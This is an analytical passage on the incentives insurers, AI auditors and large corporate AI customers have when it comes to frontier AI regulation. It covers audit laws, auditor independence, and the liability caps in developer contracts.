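A crash-test lab can buy a car from a dealer, but insurers and auditors of AI can't buy a model that its developer has kept private. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said that such limits left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Insurers therefore have a commercial reason to support rules that let outsiders examine unreleased models, even if they have little reason to ask for limits on what developers build.

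Insurers might also promote testing without meaning to. According to Tech Policy Press, companies that lose coverage may demand stronger safety standards so that they and their insurers are comfortable with AI. Allen fears that many companies would stop using AI instead. Either response would affect frontier developers only through their sales.

### Auditors who depend on developers

Illinois's audit requirement will give AI auditors guaranteed customers from 2028. Few firms are likely to qualify at first, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), because accountants tend to lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience. Firms that do qualify could charge high fees, so they have a clear interest in other states copying the law.

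Auditors would gain even more from the draft federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would require an audit every six months, and the auditor would judge whether the developer's safety plan was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. If the bill covered a dozen developers, it would create 24 audits a year, compared with 12 under a law like Illinois's, and each audit would involve more work.

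But developers choose and pay their auditors. Illinois forbids developers to make the payment depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient firm the next year. An auditor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it might hesitate to criticize them or to lobby for a law they opposed. Airbag suppliers were similarly cautious around car makers in 1981.

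The law professor Gabriel Weil compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could shop around for a generous rating. Allen answers that the government can license AI auditors and punish misconduct. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's research. Connecticut plans to license up to five verification organizations from July 2027, and their staff may not own shares in the companies they check. Licensing would discourage the worst behavior, but AI companies would still pick their own auditors. If the state assigned them, an auditor would no longer lose work by being strict.

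AIUC has a different incentive because it insures the systems it certifies. If it approves an unsafe one, it may have to pay the claims. But its founders have close ties to the companies and groups they work alongside. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and that another founder had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Any auditor will have trouble avoiding such ties, because people who understand frontier models have usually worked with the few organizations that build or test them.

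Auditors and evaluators are likely to support more testing, wider access and stricter qualifications for their own profession. They have less reason to want a pause in AI development, which would leave them with fewer models to check.

### Large business customers

Businesses that use AI may have the most to gain from shifting the cost of its mistakes back to developers. OpenAI's standard contract limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen says other developers offer similar terms. Developers usually make an exception to the limit for intellectual property claims, but not for claims over injuries or discrimination.

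Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for a model and uses it to screen job applicants. The model discriminates, and the company has to pay the applicants $30 million. It could recover at most $2 million from the developer. If its insurance excluded AI, it would have to pay at least $28 million itself. Like an auto insurer, it would pay for a fault in a product that another company designed.

This gives large customers a good reason to support strict liability for developers, but they want the product too. A rule that delays a new model may cost them sales or savings, and they may worry that lawmakers who regulate developers will regulate users next. They also have few suppliers to choose from. According to Allen, large companies often accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from anyone else.

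Most of these companies want protection from AI's mistakes. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more to get it. The questions were about insurance, though, and a company can buy a policy without persuading anyone else to support a law. If large customers enter the debate, they will probably support audits and incident reports more readily than limits on releasing models, because audits and reports would give them better information about what they are buying at little cost to themselves.
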